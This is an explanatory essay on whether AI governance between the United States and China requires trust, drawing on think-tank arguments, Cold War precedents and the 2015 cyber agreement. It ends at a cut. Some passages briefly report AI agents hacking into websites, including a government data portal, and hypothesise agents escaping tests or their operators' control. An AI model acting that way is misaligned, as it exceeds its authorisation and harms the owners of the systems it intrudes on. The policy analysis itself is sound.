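# Does AI governance between the United States and China require trust?

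## What "trust" and "cooperation" mean in this dispute

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They are also rivals, and each government doubts much of what the other says about its intentions. Governing AI between them could range from each country making its own systems safer while monitoring the other to a treaty with inspectors. People who work on the subject disagree about how much of this the two governments can do without trusting each other.

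Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called trust "not just desirable, but essential for stability" in her May 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*. Two months later, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) called trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

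Xiao and Sheehan mean slightly different things by "trust", so they could both be right. Xiao is writing about a crisis in which an AI system malfunctions, the malfunction looks like an attack, and officials have little time to work out which it is. She wants those officials to have a belief about the other government's intentions at that moment. Sheehan is writing about meetings in which a Chinese official says that his government takes some risk very seriously. His American counterpart can learn from the conversation without, in Sheehan's words, "believing that the other side is simply telling the truth". A government could discount everything that the other's delegates say about safety testing and still think a surprise cyberattack unlikely.

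Xiao also asks for less than her most quoted line suggests. She wants small practical steps "even in the absence of trust", and in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) she says that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". The dispute is therefore partly about wording, but a real disagreement remains. Sheehan hopes that talks will give each side confidence in how well the other understands the technology, but a government can understand AI well and still attack. The more competent Washington thinks Chinese engineers are, the less readily it may believe that an incident was an accident.

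The two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 but did not hold another for more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. They added a channel for AI incidents in September, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### Why one country's safeguards matter to the other

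Much of this dispute arises because AI failures cross borders through the networks that AI systems use. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites. One of these was an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If the site had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either capital would assure the other that no such attack was under way.

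A criminal group can also use a model from one country to break into infrastructure in another, or to get help making a biological weapon. Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), points out that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) endangers users in Shanghai even if a company in San Francisco built it, and vice versa. Spillover is harm that one country's AI systems cause in the other. Because of spillover, domestic rules only partly protect a country, and each government has a stake in the other's safeguards even if it dislikes the other.

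A race dynamic works in the opposite direction. Safeguards take time and money, so a government that expects its rival to skip them may fear falling behind and weaken its own rules or never write them. The rival sees this and reasons the same way. Both end up with fewer safeguards than either would have chosen alone.

Each government's expectations about the other drive this. A rival's strict rules don't help if leaders in the other capital don't know about them or don't believe they exist, and Sheehan thinks that leaders who lack information will assume the worst. They may also overestimate how much safeguards hold back an industry. Sheehan (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This doesn't prove that the rules helped, but it counts against the view that regulation must cripple an industry.

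### Interpersonal trust, political trust and confidence

Philosophers mostly treat trust between two people as the model case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most would say that it makes sense to speak of trusting a government only if such trust shares important features with trust in a person. The entry also stresses that trust usually has three parts, as in "A trusts B *to do X*." The question "Do the United States and China trust each other?" leaves out the X, and much of the confusion comes from people assuming different things for it.

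In diplomacy, interpersonal trust is one leader's or negotiator's belief that a particular counterpart will not exploit them. For example, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The remark may have been courtesy, but taken at face value it expresses a belief about two men, which lapses when either leaves office.

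Political trust is one government's belief that the other intends to keep its commitments. Chinese writers often call this "strategic mutual trust", and a 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), lists damage to it among the technology's dangers. Leaders can have a warm relationship without political trust between their governments. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi and Trump as relying on their rapport to keep relations steady.

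Confidence is an expectation about what the other side will do, based on its interests, knowledge or observed conduct rather than its good will. The writer Marek Kohn, in a passage reproduced by the research project InterPARES Trust, notes that some theorists keep "trust" for agents with intentions and "confidence" for things and processes. He cites the political theorist Russell Hardin, who has great confidence that the sun will rise but does not, in any meaningful sense, trust it to. Governments do have intentions, but one can often predict what they will do without trusting them. Beijing, for example, will probably keep policing what chatbots say about politics, because the ruling party wants to keep control of information. An American official can count on that without assuming good will.

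People we trust can betray us, while people we merely rely on can only disappoint us, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Annette Baier. Washington has miscalculated if China drops a rule that it adopted for its own purposes, but if China breaks a promise to Washington, Washington has a grievance as well.

Hardin's own theory of trust blurs this division. He calls trust "encapsulated interest": I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to look after my interests. He writes in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002, also excerpted by InterPARES Trust) that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This kind of trust doesn't require affection, so the theory can apply to rivals.

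Critics think Hardin's account explains too little. Woodruff (2008), in *Book review*, asks whether incentives can "truly whisper to the heart". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them, and concludes that Hardin's account describes reliability rather than trustworthiness. The objection probably matters less between governments, because Washington needs Beijing to act in particular ways, whatever its motives.

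What does matter is that self-interest can support two different expectations:

- Washington may expect Beijing to test its models for loss of control because a runaway system would threaten Beijing. American interests play no part in that reasoning, and this is plain confidence.
- Washington may expect Beijing to report an accident because Beijing wants to hear about the next American one. Here the American interest in being told has become a Chinese interest too, by way of the relationship. Hardin would call this trust. Sheehan might well call it confidence.

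The expectation about accident reports is also the more fragile of the two, since it lasts only while Beijing values the relationship.

*Cooperation Without Trust?*, which Hardin later wrote with two other social scientists, Cook and Levi, argues that trust, even in this thin sense, is often unnecessary because other mechanisms let people cooperate to their mutual benefit. Traders who do not trust each other can still sign a contract if a court will enforce it. Employers monitor their workers. In a small community, people keep their word for fear of losing their reputation. Distrust can even help, since it gives people a motive to build institutions that limit the damage a cheat can do. The book's example is the checks and balances that America's founders designed.

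It is uncertain how far this applies to Washington and Beijing. The book's examples come largely from societies where a state has authority over the parties, but no court can make either government honour an agreement on AI. The two governments would have to rely on reputation and monitoring instead. Monitoring also seems to replace trust more than express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past some threshold, the more A monitors and constrains B, the less A trusts B.

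### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" is as loose a word as "trust". It covers at least five arrangements, which ask very different things of the two governments.

| Level | What the governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel regulation | Each makes AI safer at home for its own reasons and owes the other nothing | China makes developers register and test their models, whatever Washington does |
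| Exchange of information | They share knowledge of risks and methods, with no promise about conduct | Officials compare ways of testing a model before its release |
| Incident notification | They warn each other when something serious goes wrong | Washington tells Beijing that an AI agent inside a Chinese network escaped from an American test |
| Reciprocal limits without checks | Each accepts a restraint because the other does, and takes the other's word for it | Both promise to keep a human involved in major military decisions |
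| Verified reciprocal limits | Each accepts a restraint because the other does, and can check | Both hold back models that fail a danger test, and outsiders repeat the test |

Parallel regulation, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", is hardly cooperation in the everyday sense. The table includes it because it reduces spillover and because Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country. It doesn't require either country to believe the other is honest, but the race dynamic can still undermine it.

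Exchanging information requires a little more of each side. The listener has to judge whether the information is true, and the speaker has to judge whether it will help a rival build something dangerous. Neither has to promise anything. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes starting with such exchanges, without yet expecting an agreement. Private experts began them years ago, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. China Focus reports twelve rounds of one such dialogue since 2019, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, and a jointly written glossary of AI terms. These talks continued while relations between the governments soured, which suggests that exchanging information is possible with little political trust. Li adds, however, that Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis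 or the state's message.

The other side's honesty begins to matter with incident notification. An attacker would also claim that an incident was an accident, so a notification that says so helps only if the recipient gives it some credence or can check it. The sender has to expect that its rival will not exploit the admission. War on the Rocks describes the channel agreed in September as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement.

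Limits that nobody verifies seem to be the hardest case for anyone who thinks trust is unnecessary. After the Shenzhen talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

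Keeping the promise could put a country at a military disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries. A side that waits for a human may lose that contest if the other secretly does not. But each government may want humans in command anyway, because it fears that a machine could start a war by mistake. In that case the agreement is closer to parallel regulation that the two presidents announced together, and it needs much less trust than it seems to.

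*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), by Xiao's Tsinghua colleague Dong Ting, describes checks such as tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and tests that third parties can repeat. If such checks worked, a government could accept a limit while expecting the other to cheat whenever it could get away with it. The need for trust therefore may not grow steadily as cooperation becomes more ambitious. It could well be greatest for unchecked promises and smaller for verified ones, which is a reason to ask about each level of cooperation separately.

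There are three positions in this dispute. The first is that the two governments need some political trust before cooperation on AI risk can do much good. The second, Sheehan's, is that each government will regulate AI for its own reasons, and talks need only show each what the other knows and does. The third is that verification can replace trust; Dong says of the advice to rebuild trust first that "the logic is sound, but the order is wrong".

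Each position fits a different level of cooperation best. Xiao's worry about accidents that look like attacks applies mainly to incident notification, Sheehan's argument to parallel regulation and information exchange, and Dong's to verifiable limits. The positions conflict when an advocate of one applies it to the others' levels, or when a limit exists without checks, as with the promise about military decisions.

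## The case that trust must come first

### When an accident looks like an attack

Xiao worries about AI accidents that look like attacks because governments may have too little time to investigate them. Suppose an American AI agent strays into the control software of a Chinese power grid and part of the grid fails. Investigators need time to work out who was behind the intrusion and why, but Xiao argues that AI systems act so quickly that a government may have to respond before the investigation is finished. Its officials then rely on what they already thought of the other side, and if they thought badly of it, they will presume the intrusion was deliberate.

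The argument depends heavily on evidence being scarce. In a hypothetical case, distrustful officials initially see a 60 percent chance that such an intrusion is an attack, while more trusting officials see a 10 percent chance. If the evidence is equally likely after an attack or an accident, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence) leaves both estimates unchanged, and the officials' conclusions depend on their prior trust. If investigators then find logs that are twenty times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the distrustful officials' estimate drops to about 7 percent and the trusting officials' to under 1 percent. Trust therefore matters most when evidence is poor, and more time or better records could substitute for much of it.

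Trust also carries a risk here that Xiao doesn't discuss. A real attacker would benefit if the victim tended to assume that an attack was an accident.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao describes the doctrine that trust must come first but does not fully endorse it. She writes that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency can build gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition. Beijing therefore tends to think that the risks of formal cooperation outweigh the benefits when distrust is deep and the technology is sensitive. Officials first ask whether any proposal helps the other side, which she thinks is why shared worries about AI have rarely led to joint action.

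She nonetheless calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic for now and recommends limited steps, such as exchanging information about accidents and opening channels for use in a crisis. In March 2026 she wrote that the purpose was "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". By May she was also recommending exercises in which the two sides practise handling a system failure, and she hoped such work would rebuild "a minimal level of trust". On this view, trust comes partly from cooperation, which narrows her disagreement with Dong over which should come first. Her position is less circular than it sounds, because two governments need far less trust to hold an exercise than to stay calm during a blackout.

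### Why Beijing reads export controls as bad faith

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. It also requires American firms to get a licence before supplying companies on a blacklist called the Entity List. Chinese commentators tend to see these measures as part of one long campaign. The introduction to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces it from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei, through Joe Biden's "small yard, high fence" (tight controls on a few technologies), to reports that the second Trump administration has considered banning Chinese AI models.

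People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary on AI on 1 June 2026, two weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks on the technology. According to Tian (2026), in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, the commentary called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation and accused "some people" in the United States of weaponising it through chip controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing. Trivium China, in *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), interpreted the commentary as a conditional offer.

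On 25 June, People's Daily Online (2026) published a longer article quoting several Chinese scholars. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said that Washington sees leadership in AI as central to its global position. She said that because attempts to block trade and research win little support, some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containing China and to rally allies against it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, said that this abuse of the concept of security had "severely undermined mutual trust in technology cooperation".

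Export controls are a particular problem for safety talks. Washington says it restricts chips for security reasons, but the restrictions also slow a competitor. When American officials then propose safety limits on the most advanced models, Beijing has to wonder whether those limits are also meant to slow China. Beijing saw another security restriction in June. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, report that the US government, citing national security, told the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang compare the order to Cold War tactics.

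People's Daily speaks for a party that wants the controls lifted and so has reason to allege bad faith whether or not it believes the charge. But American writers confirm a good part of it. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wants tighter controls to widen the American lead. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he estimates that China is about eight months behind and that stricter controls could make that eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing is therefore right that some influential Americans want to hold China back. That doesn't show that their fear of dangerous AI is a pretext, since a government can want both to stay ahead in AI and to make it safe.

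The Trump administration has made its motives harder to read. In August 2025 it let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In Fortune's view (2025), this turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December Trump announced that more powerful chips could go to China for a 25 percent share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). If a chip threatens national security, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it safer. Beijing then added to the confusion by objecting to the purchases. By mid-May 2026, Brookings reports, Chinese companies had not bought any of the H200 chips that Trump had approved for them.

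### Why American analysts refuse to trade chips for safety

If chip controls feed Chinese distrust, and American analysts doubt China's commitment to safety, the two governments could trade concessions. The United States would ease the controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls this "chips for safety" and says that Washington should reject it, as it did in 2024. He still favors some engagement, and in the same essay he urges the two governments to compare ways of testing models for extreme risks.

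Sheehan objects to offering chips in exchange for work on safety. Nobody yet knows how to keep very advanced AI systems safe, so progress takes years of effort by people who want to solve the problem. A government that cooperated only to get chips would probably not make that effort. Sheehan thinks American officials should walk away if chips are all their Chinese counterparts want.

McGuire focuses more on what China would do with the chips. He estimates that Chinese firms will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, so access to American hardware matters a great deal to them. By supplying chips, the United States would help China catch up, and would then have to hope that China kept its safety promises and did not use its stronger AI against it. Once the chips arrived, China could quickly abandon those promises and the United States would struggle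 to get the chips back, so Washington would have to do nearly all the trusting.

These objections depend on the controls being worth something to both sides. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this, arguing that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The writer Sebastian Mallaby goes further in a New York Times column that *Op-Ed* (2026) summarises. He thinks the race is already tied, partly because Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, and that Washington should work with Beijing on safety instead. If he is right, the controls reduce Chinese goodwill towards Washington and give it little in return. Beijing's lack of interest in the H200 also suggests that offering chips may win fewer concessions than it would have in 2024.

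### "Beijing intends to cheat"

The American version of the trust argument is blunter. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg say that China wants arms control for AI "because Beijing intends to cheat". They reason that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty against American companies, while China's ruling party stands above the law and can excuse its own. They conclude that the treaty would bind only the United States, and that China, which is behind, would use the delay to catch up.

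McGuire says any deal that constrained China's AI would be "impossible to verify", and that "China is unlikely to abide by it". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, titled its advice *AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don’t Sign Anything*. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke calls the impossibility of cooperating with Beijing "the prevailing assumption", though she seems unhappy about it.

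These writers cite historical precedents that fit their argument unevenly. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan openly abandoned in 1934. R Street objects that the other navies had by then planned for years around limits that Japan no longer accepted. Secret cheating is the issue only in R Street's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by building a huge weapons programme. That treaty had no inspectors. The United States had also given up biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so it lost less by keeping its word than the comparison with AI implies.

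The argument is also narrower than it sounds. It applies to limits that hold the United States back, and has little force against a hotline or an exchange of testing methods. R Street accepts this and recommends channels for managing crises. McGuire would allow a dialogue limited to safety if Washington tightened its chip controls at the same time. He even expects a deal to become possible one day, based on fear instead of trust, if China falls so far behind that it fears both American AI and American retaliation for cheating. He also expects a large American lead in AI to make cheating easier to detect, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that any agreement would be impossible to verify. Dodge and Hochberg leave no such opening, because they think the two governments' goals conflict and no amount of trust-building would help.

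### What happened to the 2015 agreement on hacking

The two countries have already tried one agreement of the kind these critics expect to fail. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies. The promise left out a wide range of other espionage, which the United States wanted to keep for its own agencies (The Diplomat, 2018). The agreement provided for no inspectors, so much of the early evidence of compliance came from private security companies that watch their clients' networks.

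Within three weeks of the deal, the security company CrowdStrike said it had evidence of Chinese violations (Addady, 2015), but later data looked better. In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, published *Red Line Drawn*, which described a notable decline in intrusions by groups based in China, although thirteen such groups had still broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan since late 2015. FireEye knew of at least two American firms that Chinese hackers had breached in 2016, and Fortune (2016) quotes an Obama official who was not ready to say China was fully complying. A year after the deal, the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that Chinese-backed hacking had declined overall. FireEye researchers also told Lawfare that attacks on Western companies doing genetic research, a field Beijing had made a priority, had fallen dramatically.

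It's hard to know how much of the decline the agreement caused. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, which fits the date better. The agreement may have hastened a change that Beijing was already making. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it noticed, so part of the decline could reflect hackers who had become more careful.

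By 2018 American officials and experts disagreed about whether the agreement still held:

- The US Trade Representative said that spring that China had violated it. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*.
- James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the same month that "most people think it's holding". He warned in Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis* (2018) that the trade war might destroy it.
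- Admiral Mike Rogers, the retiring head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told the Senate that hackers based in China had gone on exploiting American business secrets, as the Washington Free Beacon's *China Violated Obama-Xi Agreement to Halt Cyber Theft* reports.
- In November Rob Joyce, also of the NSA, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018).

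The Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs, so some caution is warranted, but the NSA was well placed to know. China probably cut back its commercial hacking for a few years, then returned to it as relations soured. That partly supports the prediction that Beijing would cheat, but it doesn't show that the agreement was worthless. American companies seem to have suffered fewer thefts for a time, and Washington gave up little, since it maintained that it did not steal for its companies anyway. Washington would lose much more if it alone complied with an agreement to hold back powerful AI models.

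### Costly signals and leaders who meet

A government that means to keep its word needs some way to show it. Any government can claim to be trustworthy, so the claim carries little information. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, works out an answer using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. For Kydd, one government trusts another when it thinks the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. A government can show that it has this preference by sending a costly signal, which is a gesture that an honest government would be willing to make but a would-be cheat would not.

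A gesture reveals whether a government is honest if an honest government would lose less by making it than it would gain from being trusted, while a cheat would lose more than it would gain. Scrapping tanks works because a government planning an invasion needs them more than one that only wants to defend itself. If the gesture is too small, a cheat will make it too, to win trust it can later betray. If it is too big, an honest government won't dare make it, for fear that the other side will take advantage.

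Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to let inspectors in. The next year he announced a cut of half a million troops. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet Union bent on expansion would have been unlikely to do all of this.

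On this view, chip controls are a costly signal of hostility. American companies lose sales because of them, so Beijing has good reason to think the hostility is real. Trump's decision to relax them might have signalled goodwill, but he attached a price, which made it look more like a sale. China might send a costly signal of its own by letting foreign experts test its best models before release, since a government hiding a dangerous capability would have the most to lose from such tests. But an honest government might also refuse, to protect its companies' secrets.

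Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, doubts that signals work on their own. An official who is sure that the other side is an enemy can explain away any concession as a trick or a sign of weakness. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Wheeler argues that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that lets them read each other's signals correctly. His main example is Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev, who met in Geneva in 1985 and in Reykjavik in 1986. In Reykjavik they came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, and they signed the missile treaty the following year. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said that he had been talking about another time when he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

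Trust between leaders may not outlast their time in office, however. When George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, he put relations with Moscow on hold for months while his staff reviewed policy. A leader's trust may also fail to bind his own government. Wheeler's book covers the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, who met warmly in Lahore in February 1999. Within three months their armies were fighting in Kashmir, because Pakistani troops had crossed the line that divides it. The rapport between Trump and Xi may have the same weaknesses.

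Other scholars think that interests are enough to explain what happened between Reagan and Gorbachev. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for example, stress that the Soviet economy could no longer afford the rivalry. This explains why Gorbachev wanted to end it, but it explains less well why Reagan believed him when many of Reagan's own officials did not. Wheeler's account is most persuasive on that question. Even so, Reagan insisted on inspections, which, unlike his friendship with Gorbachev, were written into a treaty that lasted until 2019.

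Cold War arms control suggests that trust does not have to come first. McGuire writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. Within nine months, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders are harder to negotiate with because they have never had such a fright.

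### Whether expert dialogue changes policy

Xiao puts her hopes in Track II dialogue, which is slower. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). According to the report's Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the talks have produced an interim report and three reports on terminology from each side. Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) reports that Track II talks more broadly have covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that many experts on both sides share the same worries.

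That is evidence that the experts understand each other better, but it does not show that governments act differently as a result. Xiao says that the talks reduce misunderstanding but names no policy that they changed. The participants know about this problem. Xiao hosted three of them on a podcast, Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), and one segment was titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?"

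The better evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that this worked partly because experts from the two countries had a history of contact. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, and cooperation with them stalled even though other circumstances tended to favour it. Three countries are a small sample, however, and the lack of contact was not the only obstacle. RAND notes that American officials also feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep more of them ready to fire.

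Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the stronger claim that Soviet scientists who had met American colleagues helped persuade their leaders to accept arms control. In 1986, for example, a private American group placed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This showed that Moscow could tolerate foreign monitors on its soil. But it happened under Gorbachev, who already wanted arms control and was willing to listen.

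The most likely Chinese–American counterpart is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had by then been discussing AI and international security for five years, so its members may well have made that agreement easier to reach. But both governments also had an obvious reason of their own not to let a machine make that decision.

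## The case that each country's own interests are enough

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each country's own reasons are enough to explain the nuclear statement. Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but neither made his own restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander want the new AI talks to work the same way, an approach they describe with Sheehan's word, "parallel".

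### The premises of "AI safety in parallel"

For now, Sheehan cares more about both countries getting better at building AI safely than about their governments adopting the same measures, because nobody yet knows how to keep very advanced AI safe. He expects national and political self-interest to drive each country's domestic choices.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that each government will reduce the risks because it believes its own security requires this, "regardless of what the other does". If that premise holds, a false promise would do little damage, because nobody would have relied on it.

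The two countries could still learn from each other through talks. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can help design a new pathogen or escape its operator's control, while Chinese officials know more about running a national system of registration, testing and technical standards. Sheehan thinks Americans could borrow parts of that system without its censorship, and that the next advance in safety testing might well come from China. Each government would also learn what precautions the other takes. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement as a bonus, but he doesn't expect one soon.

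Two of these premises are in tension. If each government would act safely whatever the other did, it wouldn't much matter what either knew about the other's precautions. Yet Sheehan worries that uninformed leaders will assume the worst, so he must believe that how much safety each government chooses depends partly on what it expects of the other. A weaker version of his argument still holds, in which the domestic benefits alone justify enough safety work to make a real difference.

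He also offers a standard for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety in percentages, but the standard explains why he is wary of some exchanges, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. In those cases, he would have officials discuss only their general approach to testing.

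Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of cooperating depends on the area, and they think research on verification and protocols looks particularly suitable. One difficulty with Sheehan's test is that making a system safer may also lead its owner to use it more. A technique that makes a model follow orders reliably adds little to its ability, but it could persuade an army to deploy the model.

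### Confidence in what the other side understands

Sheehan wants talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks rather than in its intentions. Understanding is harder to fake than good intentions. A Chinese official who has never thought about testing will struggle to answer if an American asks which tasks China's testers give a model and what result would stop a release. Sheehan says a dialogue often makes it "abundantly clear" whether the other side has done serious work on a risk.

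He combines this with an analysis of interests, since officials who understand a danger to their own country will probably do something about it. He calls this a source of data about what they might do, not a guarantee.

Xiao, writing for China-US Focus, rejects this reasoning. She argues that the issue is whether each country trusts the other to act with restraint, not whether they both understand the risks. The behaviour of American companies gives her some support. Thorbecke points out that Silicon Valley's leaders keep describing AI catastrophes while racing to build the technology. They understand the danger as well as anyone does. A government could also understand the danger and still race, if it thought that coming second was worse than taking the risk.

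Xiao's objection is a good reason not to infer restraint from understanding alone. It doesn't follow that trust would help much, because a government that feels it has to race will do so even if it thinks well of its rival. But Sheehan's forecast then has to rest mostly on the analysis of interests, which are harder to judge than technical knowledge.

### Three other routes to the same conclusion

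In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from just before the May 2026 summit, Kyle Chan says that terrorists and criminals could use AI against either country, and that the two governments can work against them without "broad trust". Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, proposes an emergency hotline, a common set of non-binding safety guidelines, and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts that attackers try and what they seem to want.

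In proposing the guidelines, Chan goes further than Sheehan. He wants them to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. If attackers can do that, American safeguards protect Americans only as well as the most permissive Chinese model of similar ability allows. Each government then has an interest in what the other requires, and matching rules are more useful than rules set separately. Chan's guidelines would be voluntary, but an American company may stop following them if it has to turn away customers whom a Chinese model will serve.

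In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Daniel Castro (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington distinguishes between local and global AI risks. He says each country can use its own laws to deal with local problems, such as a faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen or San Francisco, biased algorithms and privacy breaches. But a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers everyone. For these global risks, he wants the two countries to track incidents together and run joint red-team exercises, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and he says that none of this requires trust.

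That seems too quick, because a successful joint red-team exercise teaches everyone in the room how to misuse the model, so each side would have to rely on the other not to exploit what it learned. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, Sheehan mainly wants coordination, where each side pursues common goals "independently and in parallel", while Castro wants collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Castro also cites technologies such as genetically modified crops and stem-cell research, on which countries made their own rules without a single global treaty. But most disputes over stem cells were about what a society should permit at home, so they are weak evidence about dangers that cross borders.

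Thorbecke, the columnist, wants "mutual visibility", by which she means that each government can see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. She quotes Sheehan, whose idea of mutual awareness is similar, but he relies mostly on structured talks, while she also wants companies to disclose much more in public. Such disclosure could weaken her argument, because what it reveals may make Americans worry more about China. For example, she reports a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model over the past year.

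### Whether the two governments fear the same things

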